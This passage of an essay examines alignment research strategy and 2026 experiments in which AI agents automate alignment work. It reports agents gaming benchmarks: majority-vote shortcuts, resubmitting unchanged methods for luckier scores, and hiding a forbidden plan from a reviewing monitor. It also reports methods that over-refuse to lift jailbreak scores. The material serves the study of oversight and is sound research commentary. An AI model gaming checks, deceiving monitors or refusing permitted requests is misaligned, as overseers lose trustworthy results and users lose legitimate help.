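In TRACES, only 15% of the non-mission research behind the five innovations took place in the last ten years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented research. If alignment followed the same pattern, a ten-year deadline would rule out most new research of either kind, including a larger share of the undirected research. Five innovations are a small sample, and AI research moves faster than the physics and chemistry behind the electron microscope or the pill. Still, someone who expects AGI soon has a better historical argument for choosing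 directed work than someone who expects it in 2060.

Curiosity-driven research may be useful even under a short deadline. By the same figures, 85% of the non-mission research behind an innovation had already been done ten years before it. If a solution to alignment is ten years away, most of the undirected science it needs may already exist, perhaps in fields whose researchers have never thought about AI. Finding and applying that science would be directed work. On this view, it makes sense for the UK AI Security Institute to try to recruit complexity theorists and cognitive scientists, even if they have no time to found a new branch of their subjects.

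Having no second attempt has different implications from having a deadline, although people often mention the two together. A failed research project rarely does damage beyond its cost. HHMI could tolerate failures because other scientists ignored the bad papers and built on the good ones, and alignment researchers can do the same. It is dangerous, however, for a developer to rely on a method that doesn't work. Irreversibility therefore gives funders little reason to avoid risky research, but it is a strong reason to demand much better evidence before deploying a system than before funding a project.

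It also limits what a shared test can do. Speech researchers knew how much worse their systems performed in real use because users had noticed the errors. AI developers can learn about everyday faults this way, but not about faults that nobody could recover from.

Hindsight describes at least three cases, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, in which officials approved development after being assured that all the necessary knowledge already existed. The later record showed that these assurances were wrong. Designers had extrapolated from their own experience, and the more advanced the system was, the more they had to extrapolate. For Lance, about 41% of the research events took place after development had begun. The engineers were able to do the missing research during development because an unfinished missile can stay in the workshop until someone solves the problem.

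## How AI systems that do research change the choice

Human researchers did all of this earlier work, and their time was scarce. AI agents make some research labour cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running one research agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

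Cheap labour makes it much more important whether a computer can score the result. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours on an idea, and a colleague then spends two hours deciding whether it is any good. At $150 an hour, the idea costs $1,800. If an agent does the first ten hours for $40, the total falls to $340, and nearly all of it pays for the colleague. An automatic score costing $5 would bring it down to $45. With human researchers, the lack of a score added about a fifth to the cost of trying an idea. With agents, it makes the idea more than seven times as expensive. (Only the hourly rates here are real.)

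AI systems that do research strengthen the case for outcome-led research. But researchers may neglect questions that nobody knows how to score, unless they deliberately use the time these systems save to work on them.

### Which research is easy to check

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number that should go up or down, such as how often a model flatters its users. A second kind resembles ordinary science. Experts can't judge it by a single number, but they can check whether an experiment was well designed and test what else its explanation predicts. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here, including interpretability, and thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work.

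He calls the third kind conceptual research, in which people can think and argue about a question but never get to see the answer. His examples from alignment include early proposals for having AI systems debate each other and overall strategies for making advanced AI safe.

Some theoretical work isn't conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't, because it made predictions that people could test, and mathematicians can check a proof without any experiment. By this standard, although theorists set ARC's challenge to explain a 432-parameter network, it should be among the easier tasks to delegate, because anyone can compare an estimate of the network's accuracy with its actual accuracy. Soares's argument for a sharp left turn would be among the hardest to delegate.

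Evaluation matters for delegation because developers can train an AI on their verdicts, or at least keep adjusting it until its work improves. If the verdicts are poor, the AI may learn to cheat or to tell people what they want to hear. People can also judge the process behind a piece of work. A scientist who can't fully check a colleague's argument may still trust it if they know the colleague is honest and careful. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI. It would have to come from studying how the AI behaves on work that people can check, and from looking at its internals. Interpretability could therefore help people decide when to trust an automated researcher, even one whose research has nothing to do with interpretability.

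A further difficulty in alignment is that experts disagree about which existing research is good. An agent trained on Google DeepMind's judgments would learn to do different work from one trained on Soares's.

Carlsmith's analysis suggests that agents will probably take over work with a clear score first, then most experimental work, and conceptual work last. He isn't sure conceptual work will come last, since current models are already decent at philosophy and don't have to wait for experiments to do conceptual work. He also expects automated experimenters to help with the rest by running large numbers of tests on ways of supervising AI. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, some elements of alignment research are already automated, with models writing the code under human supervision.

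Whether this order is good news depends on which part of alignment research is hardest. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good at alignment research as the top human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Someone who thinks the hardest part is conceptual would expect automation to speed up the other work but not the conceptual work that limits progress.

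*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. The research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then go ahead believing that the next system was safe, whereas if the agents had failed to find a solution, developers would know that they didn't have one.

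### Agents with a number to improve

The first experiments of 2026 gave agents the easiest kind of task. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak in models by training them further.

A more ambitious experiment asked how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by how much of the gap between the two models a method recovered:

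gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Each term is a model's accuracy on test data. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, but also note that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with.

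The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics data, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could do well without learning anything about supervision. The team concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't easily exploit.

Chen and colleagues then tried to build such evaluations for ten well-known failures. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another test hidden.

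| Failure | What counts against the model | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it reads | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | New text-based games |
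| Deception | Saying something it knows is false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information when it shouldn't | Cases under European data protection law |
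| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Games where reward conflicts with ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

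Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. They could change how the model was trained, write their own training data, steer the model's activations or alter how it chose its words. They could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a more capable model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method. It couldn't change the paper after seeing the result, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code.

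This is an unusually pure example of outcome-led research. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents dropped one type of training when another began to score better. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly every case on Petri, a tool that uses another AI to invent conversations meant to provoke the failure.

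The evidence does not fully support Anthropic's claim that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities. A method failed the capability check only if it scored clearly below the original, and the tests were small enough to miss a drop of around 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in capabilities but does not show that capabilities stayed the same.

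The agents also relied heavily on ideas that people had already published, so even agents that can use any method benefit from earlier work on specific ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an earlier technique. Some of their jailbreak methods edited the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, an idea from interpretability research. Without the initial literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29.4%, although this compares only one run with the review and one without.

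### The comparison with 28 researchers

To see how people would do, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen's team then implemented each idea and ran the training three times.

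The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing its score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score would overstate that method's true quality by about 13 points. The hidden tests give some protection against this, since a method that was lucky on the first benchmarks would probably not be lucky again.

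Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with 20% for the methods of six human researchers. But the 85% is an average of only the winning methods, while the 20% is an average of all the human ideas. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. These two methods were also similar, as both trained the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

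The people's ideas didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the agents had converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. Automation may therefore not produce a diverse portfolio, since many agents running the same model may behave more like one researcher with a lot of time. However, Wen and colleagues found that different starting directions helped their agents considerably.

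In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the released model had to do well on many things besides avoiding these ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on the same kind of audit that the team used for the comparison.

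### How easily the scores went wrong

The most useful results for this dispute come from runs in which Chen and colleagues deliberately weakened the scoring. One team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model became worse than before.

Three larger teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and all improved their scores. On benchmarks they hadn't used, the average change was close to zero. Many methods also raised the score by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so a researcher who had only the benchmark would have chosen methods that refuse too much.

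Even with several benchmarks, more optimisation didn't always help. For two failures, the researchers took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard and tested them with Petri, where a lower score is safer. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the best method 2.1. On deception, the middling method scored 5.4 and the best 5.7, a difference small enough to be chance. Optimising against the benchmarks may have stopped producing real improvement, the small models may already have been about as safe as they could get, or progress may have continued too slowly to detect. The team tested only four methods for each failure, which was too few to tell which explanation was right.

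Deliberate cheating was less common. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. But the monitor used the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

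An earlier version of the report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. The team expects rare or new failures to be harder because no benchmark for them exists yet. It also worries about failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing each fix for these failures would take much longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

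### Two questions without a number

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of work. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but that were not yet public. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Agents had six days and $3,000 in model use to write a paper on each question, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results.

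The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents ran into trouble when those first hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, discarded them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. One of the original authors called this "proof by example". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

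An AI reviewer rejected every draft the agents wrote and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. This suggests that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, their judgements could help train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject good papers too.

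Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though that agent did find a dataset with real changes. They found no significant cheating in any of the runs, and the agents gave up exciting claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and these reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells the model that did well in its own study. The results may soon be out of date because Claude Opus 4.8 already has a successor, Claude Opus 5, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

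Having a score may not explain why the same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, because the studies also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents could make about 150 short attempts and report the best, while each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce one good paper. A fairer comparison would give agents the same research question with and without a score.

### Cheap labour for ambitious interpretability

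These results support two opposite conclusions about method-led research. The hopeful conclusion is that ambitious interpretability was always short of labour and will soon have plenty. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and ARC only five of its network's sixteen neurons. Carlsmith imagines agents doing such analysis on an enormous scale. Computers can also already score much of this work, for example by checking whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour or how close an estimate comes to a network's real accuracy. Agents could therefore help a method-led programme with good measures more than an outcome-led one whose proxy task is poor. If so, Google DeepMind's complaint that full understanding takes too long would be much weaker.

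The pessimistic conclusion is that agents would exploit every flaw in those measures. They could try hundreds of sparse autoencoder designs in a few days and end up with excellent reconstruction of a model's activations but no better understanding of the model. Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept refining approaches that their own reviewers had rejected, so agents might not notice that a whole line of work had stopped being useful. Gao thinks his field can improve a lot before researchers start gaming its measures, but agents could reach that point quickly.

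An experiment could compare these two ways of organising research done by AI agents. The organisers would plant hidden behaviours in a large set of models and give several teams of agents a subset to practise on. Some teams would try to improve measures of understanding, such as the tests for circuits, while others would work directly on finding the planted behaviours. After 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, the organisers would test each team's best method on models the agents had never seen, in which someone else had planted different kinds of behaviour.

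If the first group's methods keep getting better at finding new behaviours as their scores for understanding rise, cheap labour is helping ambitious interpretability produce useful results. If the scores rise but the discoveries level off or decline, the agents are exploiting the measures. The second group's results would show whether agents working directly on the outcome also exploit their measures.

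Progress could still level off for a reason other than poor measures, such as a model too small to contain anything more worth finding. The organisers could check by repeating the experiment with larger models and, separately, with a wider range of measures. If progress resumes only with the new measures, the old ones were the problem.

The experiment would need to be much larger than the Petri comparison, because reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 400 trials at each stage. The agents would be a small part of the expense. On Chen and colleagues' figures, 150 attempts cost at most about $1,000 in model use, so 1,000 attempts would cost less than $7,000 for each team, not counting the computers that train and test the models.
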